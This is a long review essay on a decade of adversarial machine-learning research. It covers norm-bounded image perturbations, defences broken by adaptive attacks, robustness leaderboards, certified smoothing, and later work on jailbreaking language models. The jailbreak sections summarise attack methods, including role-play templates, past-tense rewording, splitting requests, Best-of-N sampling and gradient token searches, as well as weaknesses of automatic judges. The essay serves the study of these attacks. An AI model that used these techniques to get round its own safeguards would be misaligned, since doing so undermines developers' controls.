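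Goodfellow had chosen the l-infinity ball partly because, in his comparison, the nearest digit of another kind was 0.76 away. He measured that distance only to digits in the collection, which are centred, straightened and clean. People can read many digits outside it, and some of those are much closer. The collection also contains misleading shortcuts. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this data, and a change of 0.4 barely affects it. A model can rely on that shortcut and score well on both ordinary and robust accuracy.

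A perfect measure of distance between pictures would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Such a measure would always put two pictures of cats closer together than a picture of a cat and a picture of anything else. With that measure and one labelled picture from each category, anyone could classify a new picture without error by finding the nearest labelled one.

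Their experiments cover only handwritten digits, the one image task on which models had become robust to large changes. For photographs, they cite other researchers' findings. A patterned change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain print, and changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. The usual limit of 8/255 is lower than both, so for photographs these findings are so far mainly a reason not to raise the limit.

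### Is robustness to small changes at least necessary?

People who work on the perturbation problem often grant that it is narrow but argue that robustness to small changes is necessary, though not sufficient. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, opens with a version of this argument, conceding that many of the settings researchers study are "rather artificial" but noting that even these are hard to solve.

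The reply assumes that the right answer is the same everywhere in the ball. That is false for digits with a limit of 0.4, where a classifier that always agreed with people would fail the formal test. Tramèr and colleagues therefore call norm-bounded robustness "not only insufficient" but "potentially harmful". The assumption looks much safer for photographs with a limit of 8/255, and the reply is correct there. Even so, a gain in robust accuracy doesn't necessarily make a system safer. A defence can move closer to meeting the necessary condition but make more ordinary mistakes, which leaves it more vulnerable to the test set attack.

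Gilmer and colleagues propose a different necessary first step, which is to withstand random changes that preserve the content, such as noise in the background. A model that can't do this won't withstand an expert who searches for the worst such changes, and an attacker without expertise is likely to try random ones. Goodfellow defended the small-perturbation work more modestly in a footnote. He thought that where it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, it is useful basic research and may help security later.

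### What attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues reasoned mostly about what a sensible attacker would do. There is less evidence about what attackers actually do, and much of it comes from asking companies. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organizations and asked which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. One financial technology firm worried about a repeat of what happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught within a day to post abuse. Two chose adversarial examples, and nobody chose physical ones such as altered signs. (The published answers add up to 29, so one of the counts is wrong.) A security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that adversarial machine learning "looks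 futuristic".

These companies may have been unconcerned because they were safe or because they didn't understand the risk. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of the subject, and 22 of the 25 that gave a clear answer did nothing to secure their machine-learning systems. The researchers also suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organizations didn't make things like cars or drones. A lack of academic interest wasn't the obstacle, since *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) counted more than 2,300 papers in six years. A newer survey of only 12 respondents, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), found that concern about these attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning.

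In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders can access, which is a more useful question. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and inspect the model, as the attacker in the cat example could. Another 34.6% reported that outsiders could submit inputs but not inspect the model. Attackers in that position have to learn by querying the model, and most of the attacks compared in the survey needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of practitioners reported a query limit in that range. Far more allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

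Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to be too generous in what they assume attackers can do, though every threat model they examined did occur somewhere. The 4.1% probably understates the exposure, because attackers can design a perturbation on their own copy of a similar model and then try it on the real one. But the figure doesn't measure how often such attacks happen.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also ran the study of a commercial phishing detector described in the first section. They report that in July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts then had to check. Most of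 these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Some of the others used tricks that attackers have relied on for decades.

Other studies of phishing support this. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness* (2024) examined 6,000 detection failures by hand and found that attackers could defeat logo-based detectors by leaving out the logo. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) showed pages that had evaded a commercial detector to 126 people. Most pages in the company's sample were poorly made, but a few of the better ones fooled nearly everyone. A phishing page has to look enough like a bank's or shop's site to fool a customer, but it doesn't have to stay within a fixed distance of an original image.

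Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in evading a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first to finish. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. For a criminal, the faster method may well be cheaper, but papers on attacks usually measure the resources an attack needs in queries. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

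Even this evidence has a gap, because the phishing pages came from those the detector was unsure about. A really successful attack would make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so the page would not be among them. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty, writing that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". Later work has added little independent support. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients to evade detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this.

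Testing with gradients can make sense even if attackers never use them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the most promising one and repeats. A gradient speeds up the same search, so a defender can use it to find weaknesses that a patient attacker would eventually find. This is a good reason to use gradients, but it doesn't justify using a norm ball to define which changes are allowed. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to choose which keywords to add to a PDF, allowing only changes that a malware author could make.

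## What did a decade of work on the perturbation problem produce?

Researchers proposed hundreds of defences against small perturbations, and other researchers kept breaking them. By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 that were weaker than their designers reported. Carlini and Wagner had exposed all 18, partly in work with Athalye. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at more than thirty.

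That is a small share of what people published. Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of preprints and found just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples, of which 1,652 might propose defences. (A language model did the final sorting and tended to include too many.) Most defences have probably never faced a serious attack by an outsider, so we don't know how many would survive. Breaking a single defence rarely counts as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to target eight or more at once. Old code is another obstacle, and Carlini and colleagues could run the code from only 46 of the 211 papers with distinct defences and public code.

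### Why the first tests misled

Robust accuracy depends on the worst point in the ball around each picture. Finding that point exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in general. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. If the attack fails on a picture, there may be no adversarial example in the ball, or the attack may have missed one, so the measured score is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

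A tutorial by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, shows how measured robustness depends on the attack, using a defended network and 50 photographs. The network labelled 46 of them correctly before any attack. Projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues made standard, left 29 correct, a robust accuracy of 58%. A stronger pair of attacks on the same network left 26 correct, or 52%.

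Many defences made a model's errors harder to find but did not remove them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the model. Seven relied on denying the attacker a useful gradient. They broke six of those completely and the other one partly.

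Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32 before it classifies the picture. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 changes nothing, since both round to 96, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixel. But the rounded picture still looks much like the original, so the attacker can run the defence normally and compute the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to an adversarial example. Other defences altered each picture at random before classifying it, and the attacker can get around these by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

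The two defences that did not hide their gradients used adversarial training. The defence from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 45.8% they had reported.

Bad tests often show what Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, where a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker. For example, some papers reported more robustness against attackers who could see inside the model than against attackers who could not. This should not happen if both attacks are well designed, because the better-informed attacker can ignore the extra information.

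### Better tests, same result

The field responded by asking for adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence they target. Almost no defence papers used them in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended model.

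Breaking the thirteen defences took no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues describe the fault as "methodological rather than technical". Designers had often tested their own defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting the attack. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the thirteen are not a random sample of the literature. But they reported every defence they had selected, and in all but one case the designers agreed that the attacks worked.

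Carlini gave a later example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A top computer security conference had published a defence that year with 92% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on a sample of them, accuracy went up to 100%. The rise meant the attack was moving in the wrong direction, so he flipped a sign in the code, a one-character change, and accuracy fell to 5%.

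Carlini finds this worrying because images ought to be the easy case. An attacker can follow the gradient there, but no such method finds all the bugs in ordinary software. The talk doesn't mention that the people who test a new defence are usually its designers, who would like the attack to fail.

### A common scoreboard

In 2020, researchers released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for a designer to get wrong. According to *RobustBench*, almost every defence was less accurate under AutoAttack than its original paper had reported. AutoAttack became the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard.

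The leaderboard accepts only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't run an optimization loop on each input. These rules exclude the main tricks that Athalye and colleagues had exposed. Tramèr and colleagues say testing can't be automatic, because every defence needs its own attack. Croce and colleagues reply that automatic tests are mostly accurate if entries follow these rules, and they invite adaptive attacks on any entry that looks suspicious. But the rules also keep an unusual defence off the leaderboard unless it comes with a proof.

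Their table of downloadable models gives these records for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255:

| Date of entry | Best robust accuracy so far |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

Carlini recalls that the trend in 2020 made him optimistic, since a straight line through it would have reached about 90% by the time of his talk. The record has since stopped moving. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the 2024 model first. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists 98 models from this leaderboard and none is newer than 2024. (Bunzel puts a different 2024 model on top, with 75.28%, but Croce and colleagues give that model 73.10%.)

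The robust accuracy figures understate the progress in one way, because defended models now make fewer ordinary mistakes. The 2024 record holder labels 93.68% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 94.78% for the undefended network in the same table. Under Goodfellow's way of choosing between models, the defended one is now better if attackers who stay inside the ball send more than

$$\frac{94.78 - 93.68}{73.71 + (94.78 - 93.68)} \approx 1.5\%$$

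of the inputs. For the classifier from Mądry and colleagues, the same calculation gave 14%. The comparison is less flattering with the best undefended classifier that Bunzel found, which scores 99.5%. If that one gets nothing right under attack, the break-even point is about 7%.

### A ceiling that people share

The 2024 record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who wanted to know whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial images made to resemble CIFAR-10. To the results they fitted a formula which, for artificial images of perfect quality, reads

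$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here L is a loss that covers both unaltered and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow, but E stays constant. In the fitted formula, E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, so scaling would not raise robust accuracy above that level.

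Matching people would also take an absurd amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would require around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end AI chips. Their record model took over 10²¹. The estimate extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training recipe, so a better recipe could make it irrelevant. The ceiling has some independent support, though.

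The record model got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, which can also read images, tried to label those 2,629. The people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked versions than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the accuracy at which the formula levels off.

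Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning at most one of the four raters chose the original label and no person chose it with confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. For instance, one attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them.

The study is small and the raters were hardly neutral, but it weakens the assumption that a change of 8/255 is too small to alter what a photograph shows. That assumption may hold for an undefended network, which an attacker can fool with changes that mean nothing to people. Most such changes don't affect a robust network, so a successful attack is more likely to alter something people see too. More than a quarter of the record model's failures may therefore be faults in the test. Without the invalid images, its score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the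 estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

### Proofs that no attack can break

A certificate avoids the cycle of defences and attacks because it rules out every attack inside a given ball, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Randomized smoothing, which several groups developed around 2019, is the most widely applicable way to get one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave it an especially sharp guarantee in 2019.

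The method takes an ordinary classifier and a picture, makes many copies of the picture, and adds random noise to every pixel of each copy. The classifier labels each copy, and the method returns the most common label. If an attacker changes the original picture slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the old one, which limits how much the votes can change.

Write σ for the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ for the winning label's share of the votes and p₂ for the runner-up's share. The winner can't change as long as the attacker's change has an l-2 size below

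$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. With σ = 0.5 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), 90% of the votes for "cat" and 10% for "dog", the certified radius is

$$r = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

A change of size s can move each vote share by at most s/σ standard deviations. At s = 0.64, this limit is 1.28 standard deviations, just enough to bring both labels to 50% in the worst case.

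In practice the vote shares are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the formula uses a cautious lower bound for p₁ and upper bound for p₂, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. The guarantee is also smaller than it may sound, because a change of size 0.64 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture moves each value by only about 3/255, well below the leaderboard's 8/255.

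*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that such guarantees may amount to "security theater", mainly because a certificate shows how far a picture is from the nearest one with a different label, but not whether its own label is right. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the model labels it guacamole, then submits it. If the model also labels most noisy copies of the picture guacamole, the system certifies that label. Researchers can spot the error because they know the correct labels of their test images, but a company that receives pictures from strangers can't.

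They add that certificates can help attackers narrow their search by showing which regions contain no adversarial examples. Certificates for one norm also give weaker protection under other norms, and typically no useful protection against rotations.

Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that partial protection is still protection. They accept this but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to drop other precautions. None of their objections is to the mathematics. An operator can prevent the leak by keeping certificates private, but only from attackers who don't have the model and so can't compute the certificates themselves. Certified wrong answers are harder to prevent, because that would require knowing the right answers.

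### Noise that a network calls a cat

The failures also prompted research into why adversarial examples exist. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all pictures that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident enough. For an undefended network, the results still look like noise to a person.

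They then measured how many dimensions the set spans. A CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, the participation ratio is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Samples with variances of 4, 4 and 0 have a participation ratio of 64/32 = 2, as expected for points spread evenly over a flat sheet. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the undefended network's classes, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

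A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture, so a photograph of a dog is almost always close to a picture the network classifies as a cat. Salvatore and colleagues quantify this with a toy model where the set is an ellipsoid. The squared distance between two random pictures is 512. The squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 when it has all 3,072.

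If this explains adversarial examples, more robust networks should have sets that have fewer dimensions and are farther from random pictures. Both predictions held across 18 networks. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, but a few of their lowest-dimensional classes produced samples that people could recognize as horses, dogs or deer.

The correlation doesn't establish causation, since training for robustness might reduce the number of dimensions as a side effect. The sampling method may also account for part of the result. When a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, samples that start as noise remain noise, and noise spans every dimension. Even so, the undefended network classifies those images as cats. Test accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because test sets contain only photographs.

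### How much of this protects anything?

A robust accuracy of 74% is an achievement on the formal problem, but it is too low for security. An attacker who can compute gradients and start from any photograph would need to try only about four photographs, on average, to find one that fools the record model (1/0.2629).

There is some evidence that robustness transfers to other kinds of damage, but it is uneven. RobustBench lists interpretability, better generalization and adaptation to new tasks among the uses of robust networks. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, but not on every kind. When Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 photographs with heavy artificial fog, the undefended network scored 74.4%, while three networks trained for robustness scored between 22.0% and 38.8%.

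There is little evidence of practical use. Gilmer and colleagues knew of none in 2018, and in 2025 Cullen and colleagues described certification projects as still far from ready for use. Neither paper surveyed deployed systems, and a company that relied on such a defence might not advertise it. But if the purpose was to protect systems, there is little evidence that thousands of papers have achieved it.

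Knowing how to test a defence is the gain most likely to last, because an adaptive attack doesn't depend on a norm. The same kind of testing applies to spam filters and malware detectors, where attackers have different options but designers can just as easily think a defence is strong because they tested it with a weak attack. Carlini says he can now tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers works, but he doesn't think anyone can do this for language models.

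## How did the field change course, and did that help?

Within about a year of the criticism from Gilmer and colleagues, researchers proposed three broader tests for image classifiers. The first let attackers submit any picture they liked, the second used images showing the effects of bad weather and bad cameras instead of attacks, and the third used attacks that a defence's designers had not prepared for.

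### Bird or bicycle

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with cash prizes. A defender would submit a program that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would get the program's full code and win if they found a single picture that every human judge considers an obvious bird but the program confidently labels a bicycle, or the reverse. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool.

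A program that always abstained could never lose, so entries also had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. People labelled every submitted picture, and only those with unanimous labels counted, so a change that altered what a picture showed could no longer distort the score.

These rules brought back human raters, whom Goodfellow, one of the organizers, had avoided by using the norm ball. Because of the raters, the contest limited each team to ten attacks a day. It also offered less to a researcher with a small improvement, since a defence either survives or breaks.

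Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks and intended to open the full contest only after someone had conclusively beaten all three. They expected many warm-up entries to be tailored to those attacks and useless against others. Seven years later, Rando, Carlini and colleagues wrote that unrestricted attacks had received some study, but the vast majority of research had stayed with attacks confined to the norm ball.

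### Fog, frost and blur

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, removed the attacker altogether. Their test, ImageNet-C, takes photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, and damages them in 15 ways, including fog, frost, motion blur and heavy compression. Each kind of damage comes in five strengths. The test measures average performance over a set C of corruptions, while the perturbation problem measures the worst case inside a ball:

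$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\Pr(f(c(x)) = y)\big] \quad \text{rather than} \quad \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \Pr(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's error rate on each one by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Suppose AlexNet gets 44% of clear photographs and 80% of foggy ones wrong, and a newer network gets 24% and 60% wrong. The newer network's score is 60/80, or 75%, which is better than AlexNet's 100%. Fog adds 36 percentage points of error for both networks, though, so the newer one scores better because it is better at recognizing things in general, and it copes with fog no better than AlexNet does.

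Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the extra error caused by corrupting photographs barely changed between AlexNet and the much newer ResNet-50. Over the same period, the error rate on clear photographs fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and the average corruption score fell from 100% to 76.7%.

Attackers had already bypassed one defence against small perturbations, but in another test it made a network's answers much steadier when pictures changed gradually, for example by tilting or brightening. A defence can therefore fail against the attacks it was designed for and still be useful for something else.

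The paper also contains rare evidence about crowding out. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that adversarial examples had become so popular that people often used "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness. They contrast this with speech recognition, where researchers paid more attention to street noise and background chatter than to adversarial audio, but they give no counts for either field.

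ImageNet-C itself became popular enough to draw criticism. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review, quotes later researchers who say that such benchmarks underestimate robustness in many applications. The benchmarks test a model on each corrupted image as if it had seen none like it before, but a camera in fog takes many foggy images, and a model could adapt to them.

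### Attacks that nobody trained for

The third test still involved an attacker. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that most defence papers tested a network on the same kind of attack it had trained on. Real attackers change their methods. The paper's example was advertisers who alter pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on older ads.

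Kang and colleagues wrote four new attacks, including one that adjusts artificial fog and one that adjusts snowflakes until the network makes a mistake. They added two existing attacks to make a set of six. A network's score on each attack is its accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy that training against that same attack achieves, so a score of 100 means the surprise cost the network nothing. These are the results for networks trained in the l-infinity ball:

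| Largest change in training (of 255) | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Score against l-infinity attacks | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on the perturbation problem, up to a limit of 4, tripled the network's score against attacks it had never seen. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 further improved the network on that problem but made it worse against the other attacks and on ordinary photographs, so a researcher who looked only at robust accuracy would have picked the wrong network.

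Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". Their table supports a milder conclusion, that solutions to the perturbation problem partly transfer and that pushing them too far undoes some of the benefit. The best network in the study, trained on perturbations within an l-2 ball, scored only 50.7 against the six attacks.

The unforeseen-attack benchmark and ImageNet-C both rely on designers not training on the test distortions. This is a weakness because anyone can download the distortions, so they are no longer unforeseen.

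### Did the criticism change what people worked on?

Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples gives a rough measure of the field's size. A reading guide by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, put the list at more than 1,000 papers. When the list stopped in September 2025, it had 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Between these counts, the list grew by an average of about 2,200 papers a year, so roughly nine-tenths of the listed work came after the criticism.

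A group at Waseda University continues the list with a classifier trained on Carlini's entries. The classifier found 2,806 more papers in the 50 weeks to September 2026, or about 2,900 a year. This rate isn't strictly comparable with Carlini's, since the classifier may include papers he would have left out.

So the criticism didn't shrink the field. It's harder to tell whether it redirected the field, because the list covers papers on every kind of adversarial example, including papers that took the critics' advice. The timing suggests that language models, the programs behind chatbots, did more to redirect it than the criticism did. Researchers kept setting records on the RobustBench leaderboard until 2024, six years after the main criticism, and Rando and colleagues describe a recent shift of attention to language models. But the records may also have stopped because further progress had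 become too expensive.

The old work also continued, and language models seem to have added a second field alongside it. Among the papers from August 2026, those ranked most typical by the classifier are still largely about images, with topics such as traffic signs, aerial photographs and object detectors for cars. Papers on chatbots and on AI agents, which are language models that can use other software, rank lower.

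### Problems without a ball

Rando and colleagues think the new problems in this second field are broad and that nobody can say exactly what would solve them, unlike the perturbation problem, which was precise but narrow. Their main example is the jailbreak, which is text that gets a language model to produce content its developer has tried to prevent.

A program can check whether a photograph's label has changed, but scoring a jailbreak requires judging whether the model's answer is harmful. Early studies searched the answer for certain phrases. Later ones mostly use another language model as a judge. This can make the results circular, because a defence could run the same judge on its own answers and withhold whatever the judge flags. It would then score perfectly whether or not it stopped anything dangerous. People aren't always better judges, since someone without expertise can't tell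 whether instructions for a bomb would work.

There is also no obvious ball of allowed inputs around an original. A harmful answer is unwanted whatever the request looked like, so the attacker doesn't have to stay close to any particular input. But if every input that produces harmful text counts as an attack, then asking the model to repeat a harmful sentence the attacker has just typed counts too.

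Searching for the worst attack is also harder. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so gradients are a poorer guide. Researchers often use a proxy for success, such as the probability that the model begins its answer with "Sure, I can help you with that". In early 2025, skilled people still found better jailbreaks than programs did. Companies also update their models without saying what changed, so a test may be impossible to repeat a month later.

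Rando and colleagues' account of unlearning shows how a precise problem can become vague. Unlearning originally meant removing the influence of one training example x. If A is the training procedure, D the training data and U the unlearning procedure, the goal was

$$U(A(D),\, x) \approx A(D \setminus \{x\})$$

where ≈ means that nobody can tell the two models apart. Retraining without x meets this definition exactly, so researchers always had something to compare a cheaper method with.

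For language models, people want to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge of biological weapons or the contents of the Harry Potter books. No single training example contains either. Much of what a model knows about Harry Potter may come from reviews and fan discussions, and a model without any knowledge of bioweapons should still be good at biology. Retraining a large model from scratch for comparison costs too much. A model that no longer answers questions on a subject may still hold the knowledge, and the attacker in this setting can often bring it back by training the model further.

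### Real security or better-defined problems?

Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that the problems have become messier because the field is finally working on real security. Researchers could have defined another simple constraint like the norm ball, for instance by studying only jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length, but they mostly chose not to. On this view, studying what attackers can do requires giving up a clean score.

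This seems right about the threat model, since someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can type anything, much as a thief can hold anything in front of a stolen phone to try to unlock it. But a realistic threat model doesn't help a researcher tell whether a defence works. Rando and colleagues want papers to state whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. A paper that exposes a vulnerability can be valuable without an exact definition of harm. For papers that aim to advance understanding, they recommend well-defined sub-problems, and warn that if the field can't solve those, it has little hope of solving the vaguer ones.

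That warning assumes the formal problem is easier than the real one, which isn't always true. An image classifier has to label every image in the ball correctly, but a company running a chatbot can refuse requests, filter answers or watch for suspicious users. Some researchers also argue that jailbreaks are a conceptually simpler problem, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, while a classifier must still label pictures of guacamole as "guacamole". Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions.

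In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for smaller problems. They blame the earlier lack of progress on the pursuit of benchmark numbers without rigorous testing, and think research on language models is about to repeat that mistake. One symptom is that researchers have lost a basic check. With images, an attack with no limits should always succeed, because the attacker can swap in a different picture. If it fails, the test is faulty. Automatic attacks on language models often fail even against undefended models, which makes it hard to tell a strong defence from a weak attack.

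They suggest testing one kind of harm at a time, starting with those a simple program can detect, such as slurs. They also propose training a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists and could measure how close each method comes to finding it, without having to define harm. Finally, they want more work on open models, which don't change between experiments.

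Schwinn and colleagues take seriously the objection that simple problems can miss real attacks. For example, people experimenting with real systems found that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models. A contest to extract a secret key would probably have missed this. Schwinn and colleagues reply that simple problems should complement such experiments. The history of the norm ball gives some reason to doubt that they would stay complementary, since Goodfellow had also thought of it as a toy game.

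They expected few outsiders to retest defences for language models, because the models are expensive to run and the attacks are inefficient. Later that year, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat most of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks.

Schwinn and colleagues also promised to revisit their arguments "one year or more" after publication and invited critics to take part. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 study with Schwinn as corresponding author, tests one of those arguments, that automatic judges are unreliable. The study isn't presented as the promised retrospective and doesn't assess the other proposals.

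### Judges that guess

For that study, researchers attacked four open language models with 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They collected answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful and had people label 6,642 of them. People considered only 1,437 harmful, or about 22%. (The paper attaches the two percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts fit the rest of its data.)

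The researchers then tried four other judges on a balanced sample, in which half the answers were harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of the time on another's. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes they were all wrong about the same answer.

These errors favour some attacks over others. An attack called Best-of-N submits many randomly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and succeeds if the judge flags any of the answers. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. After 1,000 harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success is

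$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for such errors and the lowest afterwards.

The coin-flip result applies only to answers that a judge had already flagged. Most attempts end in a plain refusal, which judges probably recognize, so their accuracy over all answers would be higher. The study also can't show how many real successes judges miss. But papers count flagged answers as successful attacks, so the errors directly affect published results.

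As a remedy, the paper proposes a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. This makes scores more trustworthy, but it selects harms by how easily a program can recognize them. A benchmark built this way could easily leave out subtle propaganda, which the paper suggests is harder to judge than explicit violence.

### What an attack costs

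Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, question the success rate itself. If one model gives in at once and another on the tenth attempt, a test that allows ten attempts scores them the same. Cryptographers and other security researchers have long measured how much work it takes to break a system, and Ehghaghi and colleagues do this for language models by counting arithmetic operations. Running a model once takes about

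$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the length of the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion operations for 250 tokens. An attack's cost is the total over all its steps.

They compared attacks on three sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5. The gradient attack searches for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply. The template attack puts the request into ready-made wording, such as a role-play. The table shows how many trillion operations each needed, on average per request, to succeed on half the requests:

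| Parameters | Gradient attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 |

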